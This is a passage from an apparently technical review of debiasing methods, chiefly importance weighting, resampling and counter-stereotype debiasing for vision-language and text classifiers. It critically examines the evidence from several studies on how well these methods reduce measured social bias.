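A more fundamental objection to weighting is that its effect may not last. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from the unweighted one. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports broadly consistent results.

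The explanation depends on the shape of the loss. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the logit of the correct answer exceeds that of the alternative. When m is large, the usual loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight k gives

k × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log k))

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting log k from the margin. For k = 256, this is 5.5. That is a lot when the margins are around 1 or 2. But if the model can classify every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its logits, so the margins keep growing. Once they are in the hundreds, a shift of 5.5 hardly matters.

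In a classifier with only two training examples, weighting the loss moves the best boundary less as the scale of the logit grows. One example has the label "no" and lies at 0 on a line, and the other has the label "yes" and lies at 1. The logit is s(x − t), where t is the boundary between the two answers and s is the scale. Without weights, the best boundary is at 0.5. If "yes" has a weight of 10, the best boundary is at about 0.38 when s = 10 and 0.49 when s = 100, and it approaches 0.5 as s grows further.

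With more examples, the boundary of a linear model approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one that leaves the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally described this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how heavily each one is weighted. Repeating examples doesn't help either, because ten copies of a picture are all in the same place.

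Dropping examples can have a lasting effect because it may remove those nearest the decision boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that removing some of the cat or dog images changed the network's predictions even after long training, and that weighting the remaining images did not undo the change. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports a similar contrast between dropping and weighting in large models.

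*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains when dropping data should help. A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the classifier's boundary towards the smaller group. Trimming the larger group corrects this if the data have tails, as in a bell curve, but makes no difference if the data are spread evenly between fixed limits. The groups in a balanced dataset are already the same size, so this theory gives no reason to trim either one.

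### How general the fading is

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. The paper's main theorems require the weights to settle at positive values. The weights in counter-stereotype debiasing would meet this condition if Skew went to zero, since they would all return to 1.

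Their argument is simplest for a linear model with a squared-error loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's input to the parameters, and weighting the examples changes only those multiples. If no input is a combination of the others, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero ends there. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and a method that keeps increasing the weight of the worse-performing group all arrived at the same parameters.

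In this result, the final parameters depend on the examples and the starting parameters, which makes a pretrained model harder to debias. If part of the model's bias lies in directions that the fine-tuning examples do not affect, that part will remain after training regardless of the loss weights, though more varied examples could affect it.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions, however:

- The model is linear, or a fully connected network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model during training.
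- Training uses a small learning rate and continues for a very long time.
- The model can fit all of its training data.

No language model in ordinary use satisfies the first assumption exactly, and short fine-tuning does not satisfy the second. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can make weighting useful on some easy tasks, but cite evidence that it often fails to help in real applications.

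A penalty on large parameter changes can also preserve the effect of the weights, but Zhai and colleagues show that it must be strong enough to stop the model from fitting the data closely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise concludes that weighting needs regularisation to make a difference.

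Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the problem comes from the loss, not the size of the model. The usual loss falls exponentially as the margin m grows. They replace this exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. A weight of k then gives k/m, which is the same as dividing the margin by k, so the weight matters just as much when the margins are large. In the example with two points, a weight of 10 puts the boundary at 0.24 at any scale.

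Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on image classifiers trained until they had fitted every training example. Weighting had little effect with the usual loss but improved accuracy with the new one. Classifiers trained with the weighted new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the weighted usual loss. Weighting also helped with the usual loss when training was stopped early. Weighting examples can therefore work in a large network, but a developer who wants the effect to last through long training may have to change the loss too. The study did not test language models.

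More recent theory largely agrees that neither weighting nor resampling does much once the training loss reaches zero. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) starts from this finding and analyses alternatives, such as requiring a larger margin for rare classes or adjusting the logits after training. It shows that both can correct an imbalance when well tuned. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only the last layer of a network when that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. The model then has to trade some errors against others, so the loss weights still affect the result at the end of training.

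### Short fine-tuning runs

Most debiasing runs end long before the effect of the loss weights would fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the more heavily weighted models took more than 100 passes to settle. The number of passes is only a rough guide, because a large model might fit a small, repetitive dataset much faster. The margins on the training examples would be a better guide. If they are much larger than log k, the loss weights have little remaining effect.

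In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) offer a theory of why loss weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weighting, it improved on all four together and did well by step 70.

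Their simplified model explains the delay. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the extra time needed to learn the last distinction, relative to the first, is √R − 1. For R = 10, this is 2.16. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency reduce it to 0.13, and keep it from exceeding 0.41 for any R. The model eventually learns the same thing with or without these weights.

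This is good evidence that weights can matter in a short training run, but it doesn't show that a balanced dataset needs them. With equal numbers of examples, R is 1 and the predicted delay is zero even without weighting. The model also starts with parameters close to zero, so it has no stereotypes from pretraining. The case for weighting balanced data still depends on a calculation like the earlier one for the two groups of nurses, in which the bias is present from the start.

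*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) shows that the best weights for fine-tuning a language model also depend on whether the optimiser is SGD or Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so doubling every weight changes almost nothing. Any advantage from weights averaging more than 1 would therefore largely disappear, and only their relative sizes would matter. Adam also takes smaller steps when gradients are noisier. With single-example batches and the balanced shares of 0.3 and 0.7, weighted steps would be about 7% smaller than resampled ones if the two groups had gradients of similar size.

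Finally, the effect of weighting does not always fade when a model trains on text. A model can fit every example in an image dataset where each picture has one correct label, but in text the same opening can have several continuations. "The nurse said that" may lead to "he" in one sentence and "she" in another, and no model can give both a probability of 1. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proved that a linear model with fixed representations of the text, if flexible enough, learns the odds between the continuations that appear in the data. Weights permanently change the odds it learns. If "he" and "she" are equally common after an opening and "he" has three times the weight, the model's target becomes 75% "he", and longer training brings the model closer to that imbalance.

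## The direct test on four vision-language models

Cheng and colleagues tested their argument on four vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and reply in text. Fine-tuning with bias-based weights left less bias than equal-weight fine-tuning in every main comparison they report. The reason is less clear, because the weights may also have made the training stronger overall.

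### How counter-stereotype debiasing works

Counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD) needs the model's own labels for the training images. These give a Skew for each pair of attribute and concept, such as "male" and "nurse". The method then has three steps:

1. **Score each image.** Look up the Skew of the person's gender, race and age for the image's true concept, and take the value furthest from zero. Call it S.
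2. **Resample.** If S is positive, keep the image with probability 1/(1 + S). Otherwise keep it and add the size of S to a running total for that attribute and concept. When the total passes 1, add a second copy of the current image and reset the total to zero.
3. **Weight the loss.** Multiply the image's loss by e^(−S).

This weight is the group's true share divided by its predicted share, as in the calculation for the two groups of nurses. Cheng and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on class imbalance, where rare classes get larger weights, and replaced class frequency with Skew.

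Suppose women make up 80% of the people the model labels "nurse" but half of the true nurses, and gender is the most biased attribute. S is then 0.47 for women and −0.92 for men. Resampling keeps 68% of the pictures of women and duplicates half of the pictures of men, so the new dataset has 2.2 men for every woman. Loss weighting multiplies the loss by 0.63 for women and 2.5 for men, a ratio of 4. When both methods are used, male nurses get almost nine times the total weight of female nurses.

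The table gives the factors for a range of scores. "Copies" is the average number of times an image appears in the resampled data.

| Score S | Copies | Loss weight | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| −0.92 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| −1.6 | 2 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| −2.88 | 2 | 18 | 36 |

Resampling accounts only roughly for the strength of the bias. Because the running total resets to zero instead of carrying over the remainder, a score of −0.51 produces as many duplicates as a score of −1. At any score below −1, every image appears twice.

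CSD gives one score to each combination of attributes and concept, such as old female scientists. CMSC, the dataset of 18 social concepts, has 504 such combinations, with about 95 training images each. Some images in a combination may be much harder for the model than others, but CSD treats them all alike. The experiment can therefore test whether weighting groups by bias helps, but not whether weighting individual images would help more.

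Using only the most biased attribute can also give odd results. Suppose the model underrepresents male nurses, with a Skew of −0.92, but overrepresents white nurses even more strongly, with a Skew of 1.0. A picture of a white male nurse gets a score of 1.0, so CSD drops half of these pictures and multiplies the loss on the rest by 0.37, even though the model already underrepresents male nurses. White female nurses get the same score, so CSD makes no adjustment for gender among white nurses.

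### The models and the tests

The four models were LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, Qwen-VL-7B and Bunny-8B. All are open models from 2023 or 2024, and they are small by current standards. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned each one on CMSC in four ways: with equal weights, with resampling only, with loss weighting only, and with both. They updated all the parameters, and each run took about 18 GPU hours.

In their 2024 preprint, Cheng and colleagues measured bias on three sets of images: the held-out part of CMSC; SocialCounterfactuals, the generated dataset of occupations; and FairFace, which consists of real photographs and so tests whether the effect carries over from generated images. FairFace has no labels for occupations or other concepts, so they adapted the labels from SocialCounterfactuals, but they don't explain how they matched them to photographs. A photo of a stranger's face usually doesn't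 show what the person does for a living, so the FairFace scores are best read as showing which groups the model favours when it has to guess.

Each set gives a MaxSkew for the most over-assigned group and a MinSkew for the most under-assigned group. With four models, this makes 24 comparisons between any two methods.

### Less bias in every comparison

Loss weighting and resampling each beat equal-weight fine-tuning in all 24 comparisons, and combining them beat either one alone in all 24. Loss weighting did better than resampling in 13 comparisons and worse in 11. Resampling did better in five of the six comparisons on LLaVA-13B, while loss weighting did better in five of the six on LLaVA-7B, so the better choice may depend on the model.

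The next table shows MinSkew on two of the three test sets. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Test set | No fine-tuning | Equal weights | Resampling | Loss weighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | CMSC | −1.62 | −0.71 | −0.70 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| LLaVA-7B | FairFace | −2.88 | −1.02 | −0.92 | −0.89 | −0.86 |
| LLaVA-13B | CMSC | −1.67 | −1.51 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −0.82 |
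| LLaVA-13B | FairFace | −3.36 | −1.31 | −0.82 | −1.05 | −0.71 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | CMSC | −1.51 | −0.82 | −0.74 | −0.64 | −0.62 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | FairFace | −1.63 | −1.39 | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Bunny-8B | CMSC | −1.58 | −0.82 | −0.81 | −0.79 | −0.77 |
| Bunny-8B | FairFace | −1.14 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.90 |

The clearest case for weighting is LLaVA-13B on CMSC. Equal-weight fine-tuning barely helped, while CSD cut MinSkew by about half. After equal-weight training, the most neglected group for a typical concept got about 22% of the labels it should have had, compared with about 44% after CSD. On LLaVA-7B, equal-weight training produced most of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues highlight that loss weighting improved this model's MinSkew on FairFace by 70%, but equal-weight training alone improved it by 65%.

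Compared with equal weights, CSD reduced the Skew measures by 5% to 83%, with a median of 25%. The median reduction was 19% for loss weighting alone and 8% for resampling alone. Loss weighting therefore typically helped more, although the two methods came out ahead in about the same number of comparisons.

If weighting works because it concentrates on strong stereotypes, it should help most where equal weights leave the most bias. The MinSkew results fit this prediction. The three worst scores after equal-weight training were −1.51, −1.39 and −1.31, all on LLaVA-13B and Qwen-VL. CSD improved these three the most, by about 0.6 to 0.7 each, and improved no other MinSkew score by more than 0.22. But a large remaining bias also leaves more room for improvement, and an equal-weight run that scored badly by chance would produce the same pattern.

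Cheng and colleagues also report that CSD removed the noticeable outliers that equal-weight training had left in LLaVA-13B's scores on CMSC. This result is the closest they come to testing the claim that equal weights fail to remove the strongest stereotypes. It adds less evidence than the 24 comparisons do, because some of those scores are too high for a balanced test set.

The fairness gains came with little loss of general ability. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on VQAv2 (general questions about images), MMBench (multiple-choice questions) and TextVQA (questions about text in images). The largest drop from the original model after CSD was 0.51 points, for Qwen-VL on TextVQA. Equal-weight training lowered the same score by 0.53 points. LLaVA-13B scored slightly higher after CSD than after equal-weight training on all three benchmarks. The paper reports these scores only for the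 combined method, so the effect of each remedy alone on general ability is unknown.

The only other method compared with CSD was an adaptation of POPE, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a method for dealing with hallucinations. It involves no training, and it made MinSkew on CMSC worse for all four models. Outperforming it therefore shows little about CSD, and the comparison with equal weights matters more.

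### How much could be chance

The tables give one number for each model and method, with no repeated runs or error bars. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order usually gives slightly different results, and some of the differences in the tables are tiny. On LLaVA-7B, resampling improved MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.4865 to 0.4838, which could easily be noise.

The 24 wins out of 24 are weaker evidence than 24 independent wins would be. Each model's six scores come from the same fine-tuned copy, so one lucky run could produce all six wins. In the worst case, there are only four independent comparisons, one per model, and a useless method would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four.

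The preprint's results make luck a less likely explanation. Cheng and colleagues ran the same four kinds of training on SocialCounterfactuals instead of CMSC. Both remedies again beat equal weights in all 24 comparisons, and the combination again came first in all 24. Loss weighting beat resampling in 16 comparisons and lost in 8. With eight models fine-tuned by each method, the chance that a useless method would win every comparison falls to at most 1 in 256. Some of the gains were large. On FairFace, LLaVA-13B had a MinSkew of −1.79 after equal-weight training on occupations, compared with −0.85 after CSD.

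The combined method beat the better of its two parts in all 48 comparisons, including several near-ties (0.5532 against 0.5534, 0.4022 against 0.4023, and 0.7672 against 0.7688). Ordinary variation between runs should reverse a few results this close. Either these runs varied very little or the published ones are not a random sample of all the runs. Repeating each run a few times would show which explanation is right.

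There are also signs of errors in the numbers. LLaVA-7B's MinSkew on FairFace after CSD is −0.8622 for training on both CMSC and SocialCounterfactuals. Qwen-VL's scores on the three general benchmarks also match to two decimal places across the two training sets, both with equal weights and with CSD. Some of these figures were probably carried over from one experiment to the other. In the text, Cheng and colleagues credit resampling with a MinSkew of −0.6193 for Qwen-VL on CMSC, but their results table lists that score for the combined method and −0.7414 for resampling alone. These problems don't overturn the main result, since the other comparisons support it, but they are a reason not to rely on any single number.

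### The two remedies differ in strength

The loss weights were often much stronger than the resampling, so the two methods' similar results do not show that they work about equally well. At a Skew of −2.88, LLaVA-7B's average MinSkew on FairFace before fine-tuning, the loss weight is about 18, while resampling can at most double how often an image appears. On CMSC, the dataset used for training, the same model's MinSkew was −1.62, which would still give a typical concept's most neglected group a loss weight of about 5.

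This means the experiment can't test the theory that resampling should be more stable because its gradients are less noisy. A fair test would give both methods the same factors, for example by showing an image five times in one run and multiplying its loss by 5 in the other. Resampling still won 11 of 24 comparisons with the weaker factors, so it might have done better with stronger ones. It might also have done worse, because a model that sees the same few images many times can memorise them.

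The same problem affects the combined method. It multiplies the factors of the other two methods, so it emphasises neglected groups more than either does alone. It may have ranked first because of this stronger emphasis, not because the two techniques complement each other. Loss weighting alone, with somewhat larger weights, might do just as well and would be simpler.

Cheng and colleagues could have tested the central claim more directly with another control, shuffling the weights between groups so that they no longer matched the model's biases. If shuffled weights reduced bias as much as the real ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than matching weights to bias. Other causes seem unlikely to explain the whole benefit, but without this control we can't tell how much they explain.

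### The learning-rate problem

One alternative explanation is that weighting simply makes the model learn more. Cheng and colleagues divide the weighted loss by the number of images, not by the sum of the weights, so the weights need not average 1. In the example of the nurses, with half the pictures showing women and half showing men, the average is

0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.56

For a single attribute, the average weight is the sum of (true share)² / (predicted share) over the groups. This is 1 when the true and predicted shares match and greater than 1 otherwise, so a more biased model gets larger weights overall. When the score can come from any of three attributes, the average could fall below 1, but this is probably uncommon because Skew has no lower limit and its most extreme values tend to be negative.

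With plain stochastic gradient descent, an average weight of 1.56 is much like raising the learning rate by 56%. Adam would cancel most of the increase, but Cheng and colleagues do not name their optimiser. Adam is the usual choice for models of this kind, so the problem is less serious but still possible.

Resampling has a similar side effect with any optimiser, because it adds training steps. In the nurse example, the resampled dataset is 9% larger than the original, so each pass through it has 9% more steps. If women made up 98% of the "nurse" labels, the resampled dataset would be 30% larger. Unless equal-weight training got the same number of extra steps, some of resampling's advantage may come from longer training.

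Stronger training can reduce bias by itself. When Cheng and colleagues raised Bunny's learning rate fiftyfold, its MinSkew on FairFace improved by 0.21, but its TextVQA score fell sharply. They probably used CSD for this test, with SocialCounterfactuals as the training data.

Doubling the learning rate of equal-weight training might have improved Bunny's MinSkew as much as CSD did. A fiftyfold increase is between five and six doublings, and if all of them helped equally, each would improve MinSkew by about 0.037. With the same training data and Bunny's usual learning rate, equal weights and CSD differed by 0.036 (−1.103 against −1.067). This only shows that the explanation is possible, because the doublings may not have helped equally and equal-weight training may respond differently to the learning rate.

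The larger gains are harder to explain this way. LLaVA-13B's MinSkew on FairFace was −1.31 with equal weights and −0.71 with CSD, and its general scores rose slightly. If CSD had worked mainly like a large increase in learning rate, the model would probably have lost some general ability. A small increase, however, would not show up in the general scores, because the chosen rates were already low enough to preserve them.

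The choice of learning rates may also have favoured CSD. The preprint reports rates of 0.0000005 for LLaVA, 0.000001 for Qwen-VL and 0.0000001 for Bunny. If Cheng and colleagues chose the rates for LLaVA and Bunny by testing CSD, equal-weight training might have worked at a higher rate and removed more bias. The fairest test would be to train with each method at several learning rates and compare the remaining bias at the same level of general ability.

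Fine-tuning can also be too weak because it updates too little of the model, and they tested this on LLaVA-7B. Its MaxSkew on CMSC was 1.48 before fine-tuning. Training only the language component lowered it to 0.98, and training only the visual component lowered it to 1.00. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, lowered it to 0.99. Training the full model with equal weights lowered it to 0.81, which is 0.17 to 0.19 below the partial methods. Using CSD instead of equal weights on the full model lowered it by another 0.25, to 0.56.

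### Training and testing with the same measure

CSD sets its weights using Skew, and Cheng and colleagues also use Skew to evaluate it. This gives CSD an advantage on that measure, and it may do less well on other measures of bias. The test images are separate from the training images, however, so CSD cannot succeed just by memorising the training images.

The paper does not report how often the models chose the right concept. Skew does not measure this, and the general benchmarks test other skills.

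Cheng and colleagues also ran a small user study in which people saw an image with two answers, one from the original LLaVA and one from the CSD version, and chose the more appropriate one. The CSD version received 85% of the votes. This is some evidence that its answers were sensible, but the study didn't compare CSD with equal-weight fine-tuning, which might have beaten the original LLaVA by a similar margin.

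It is also unclear whether CSD reduces bias in tasks other than choosing from a list of labels. Users of these models are more likely to ask for a description of a photo than whether the person in it looks like a good student. A description can get the person's role right and still be biased in what it emphasises, and Skew would not measure that bias.

### Biases that the training data leave out

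Weights based on measured bias can only help with biases that someone has measured. In further experiments, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only one of CMSC's three groups of concepts (personality, responsibility or education) and tested it on all three, as well as on SocialCounterfactuals and FairFace. CSD did better than equal weights in 118 of the 120 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, LLaVA-7B was both fine-tuned and tested on personality, and its MaxSkew was 1.67 with equal weights and 2.00 with CSD.

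Some of the gains were much larger than in the main experiment. Qwen-VL's MinSkew on the education concepts was −2.82 before training. Equal-weight training on those concepts improved it only to −2.47, while CSD brought it to −0.53. Bunny's MinSkew on the same concepts was −3.70 after equal-weight training and −1.84 after CSD.

But a method can beat equal weights and still leave the model less fair than it was before training. Training Qwen-VL on the personality concepts moved its MinSkew on FairFace from −1.63 to −3.16 with equal weights and to −3.10 with CSD. The most neglected group got about a fifth of the labels it should have had before training, and about 4% or 5% afterwards. Training on the responsibility concepts did similar damage, moving MinSkew to −3.47 with equal weights and −3.01 with CSD. MaxSkew improved slightly in all these cases, so looking only at over-assigned groups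 would have hidden the problem.

It makes sense that CSD did not prevent this. If Qwen-VL rarely labels old people "pleasant", CSD trains it more on images of pleasant old people. That training doesn't address which groups the model associates with particular jobs, and changing the parameters for one purpose can make the model worse at another. Bias-based weights change how much the model learns from each image in the dataset, but they do not add missing images.

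For Qwen-VL on FairFace, the choice of training data mattered far more than the weights. Training on all 18 concepts with equal weights gave a MinSkew of −1.39, compared with −3.16 for personality alone. Switching from equal weights to CSD improved the personality-only model by 0.07. The pattern was less extreme for LLaVA-7B, where training on any of the three groups improved MinSkew on FairFace.

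The scores for separate groups of concepts are not directly comparable with the main results. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-VL's MinSkew was −2.47, −2.53 and −2.82 on the three groups but −1.51 on CMSC as a whole. Since MinSkew is an average over concepts, the overall score should fall within the range of the group scores. The model may have been choosing from different lists of concepts in the two tests, which would change its answers.

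### An independent replication

In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared CSD with their own debiasing method. They trained Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, on 34,197 images from CMSC. Their equal-weight comparison was a version of counterfactual data augmentation. They measured the average absolute value of Skew on 2,000 held-out images.

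| Training | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Equal weights | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| CSD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

CSD performed best on all three attributes. Lin and colleagues had no reason to favour it, so this result is useful support for the original finding. For gender and race, though, equal-weight training alone removed more than 80% of the skew, leaving almost nothing for CSD to fix. The remaining differences of 0.01 and 0.02 are small enough to be noise in a single run.

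Equal weights may have done so well because the training was strong. Lin and colleagues used five passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00001, which is 20 times the rate Cheng and colleagues used for LLaVA and 100 times the rate for Bunny. This fits the calculation for the two groups of nurses, in which equal weights remove the bias if training goes on long enough. The models also differ, so the learning rate is not the only possible reason. Lin and colleagues found that the model's answers stayed about as fluent after CSD, but they did not check its scores on benchmarks like TextVQA. Training this strong may have done harm that they did not measure.

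Age skew is the exception. Equal-weight training made it slightly worse, and CSD reduced it by only 15%. The dataset may be partly responsible, since for the three school-related concepts, CMSC's pictures of old and young people differ in more than age. If all the remaining age skew came from these three concepts, an average skew of about 2 for each would produce an overall score of 0.34. Lin and colleagues do not break the result down by concept, so this is only a guess.

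The comparison also has a flaw that could have helped CSD. Both methods used the same learning rate and number of passes, but the equal-weight model also trained on text and image-generation examples, while CSD trained only on labelling images. The extra tasks may have interfered with the one the test measured, though they helped with image generation. When the model generated pictures of people in various occupations, equal-weight training made the results more balanced by gender, race and age. CSD left the balance by age unchanged and made the balance by gender and race slightly worse. It also had no measurable effect on bias in generated text.

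Lin and colleagues did not test resampling and loss weighting separately, so the only evidence on which has the larger effect comes from Cheng and colleagues. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) compares methods including full fine-tuning, LoRA and pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B, but none of them weights examples by bias.

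## Selecting and weighting examples in text models

Counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD) gives every picture of an old female scientist the same score. Sentences can be scored individually, because a program can swap the gender words in a sentence and compare the model's outputs for the two versions. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, used this comparison to decide which counterfactual examples to add to the training data. Their classifiers were fairer than those trained with full counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and used less than half as much data.

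### The gender equity score

The classifiers had to detect sexist or toxic comments, and the gender of the person mentioned should make no difference to the answer. For each comment, the model produces one logit for "toxic" and one for "not toxic". The gender equity score is the distance between the two sets of logits:

score = √( (change in "toxic" logit)² + (change in "not toxic" logit)² )

Suppose a comment about a man has logits of 0.2 for "toxic" and 1.0 for "not toxic", and the same comment about a woman has 0.5 and 0.8. The logits change by 0.3 and −0.2, so the score is √(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.36. The probability of "toxic" rises from 0.31 to 0.43. In the paper's examples, "okay king of the Wikipedia Nazis" has a score of 0.36 when "queen" replaces "king", while "Kate you stupid woman!" scores only 0.11 when compared with "Kareem you stupid man!". A comment without gender words scores zero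 because the swap leaves it unchanged.

Unlike Skew, this score has no sign, so it measures how much gender affects the model's output but not which gender the model treats more harshly. Both versions of a comment get the same score. The score can also be large when the probabilities don't change. For example, if both logits rise by 0.25, the score is 0.35.

Zayed and colleagues used the scores as follows:

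1. Train the model for one pass through the data and score every comment. Repeat this from five random starting points and average the scores.
2. Keep a random 30%, 40% or 50% of the original comments.
3. Add the highest-scoring counterfactual examples, up to half of them.
4. Train on this selection with the ordinary loss.

The experiments used 16,907 tweets, 159,686 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 125,000 comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. The models were BERT and its successor RoBERTa, and each experiment used five random seeds.

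### Was it the score or the pruning?

The main fairness measure was demographic parity, which here is 1 minus the difference between the shares of test sentences the model flags before and after the gender swap. The selected data did better than full CDA on this and two related measures, for both models and all three datasets. The models' area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by no more than 3%.

Random pruning also did fairly well against CDA. Choosing the highest-scoring counterfactual examples did better than choosing them at random, and choosing the lowest-scoring ones did worst. All three rules used random originals, and the mix of originals and counterfactual examples was chosen from the same 18 options for each, so these results are good evidence that the score identifies useful examples.

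The advantage over full CDA is harder to interpret because the researchers tried 18 mixes for the pruned datasets and chose the one with the best demographic parity within the 3% limit on AUC, while CDA had one fixed mix. The best mix varied a lot. For BERT, it was 30% of the originals and 10% of the counterfactual examples on Wikipedia, but 40% and 50% on Jigsaw. The researchers chose settings on validation data but measured demographic parity on synthetic sentences, and they don't mention setting some of those sentences aside for tuning.

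A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, since the number of passes stayed the same. A less trained classifier might flag fewer comments, which tends to shrink the gap between the groups, since a classifier that flags nothing has perfect demographic parity. The limit on AUC doesn't rule out a drop in flagging, because AUC depends on how the model ranks comments, not on how many it flags.

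The experiments also lack a simple control that adds counterfactual examples only for tweets with a gender word, which would require no bias score. CDA just adds an exact copy of any tweet without gender words. The Twitter dataset contains only 1,617 gendered pronouns, so at least 90% of the tweets have none, although some have names or other gendered words. If the control worked as well as the gender equity score, the benefit would come from dropping duplicates and not from finding the strongest stereotypes.

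### How stable the scores are

A score is only useful for selecting examples if it doesn't change much from one training run to the next. Zayed and colleagues compared the comments selected using the averaged score with those selected using the score from a single run. The overlap was more than 60% when they kept the top 10% of comments and more than 80% when they kept 30% or more. Scoring after two to five passes instead of one also gave an overlap above 80% when they kept at least 30% of comments. The sets selected using BERT and RoBERTa also overlapped considerably.

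These figures probably overstate how reliable the ranking is. Each run makes up a fifth of the average it is compared with, and comments without gender words score zero in every run. If exactly 30% of the comments contained gender words, the top 30% would be the same in every run, however noisy the scores were. The 60% overlap at the top 10% is more informative because the strongest stereotypes should be there. It is well above the 10% expected by chance, but a single run would still miss up to 40% of the comments selected using the average.

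A developer can also avoid selecting examples and instead add a penalty to the loss for differences between the model's outputs for a sentence and its counterpart. Counterfactual logit pairing does this with logits, so pairs with equal logits add nothing to the penalty. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that this method made toxicity classifiers more consistent when identity words changed, without making them less accurate. The effect on fairness between groups varied.

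### When swapping pronouns is not enough

A model can ignore pronouns and still treat real men and women differently. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, showed this with nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They hid the job titles, trained BERT to predict each person's occupation and measured two gaps:

- **The statistical gap** compares real people. For example, it is the share of female nurses whom the model correctly identifies as nurses, minus the share of male nurses.
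- **The causal gap** compares two versions of the same biographies, one with female pronouns and titles and one with male ones.

The table gives both gaps in percentage points, combined across occupations as a root mean square and averaged over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| CDA | 95.65% | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling | 95.69% | 6.16 | 0.81 |
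| Undersampling | 94.95% | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Loss weighting | 95.51% | 4.63 | 0.38 |
| CDA + oversampling | 95.67% | 5.49 | 0.12 |
| CDA + undersampling | 95.09% | 4.67 | 0.13 |
| CDA + loss weighting | 95.78% | 4.60 | 0.15 |

CDA removed about 90% of the causal gap but only 13% of the statistical one, which is within the variation between runs. Loss weighting removed 38% of the statistical gap. Combining the two methods almost exactly matched the better method's result on each gap, with no loss of accuracy. The pattern was similar for ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT.

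These weights were based on counts in the data, not on the model's bias. Under a standard formula, each group's weight is the share it would have if gender and occupation were unrelated, divided by its actual share. If women were the subjects of half of all the biographies but 90% of the nurses' biographies, female nurses would get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and male nurses 0.5/0.1 = 5. The experiment shows that weighting can add to the benefit of CDA, but it doesn't test whether weights should depend on how strong a stereotype is.

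An experiment with a simpler model shows why weighting the examples helped. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only which words appear in a biography, then set its weights for pronouns and titles to zero. The causal gap became exactly zero, but most occupations still had a statistical gap. Other words, such as the name of a women's college, can also be related to gender. CDA leaves them in place, but example weighting applies to the whole biography. In the combined method, a male nurse's biography and its female-pronoun copy both get the large weight of the original, so whatever else is typical of male nurses' biographies counts for more too.

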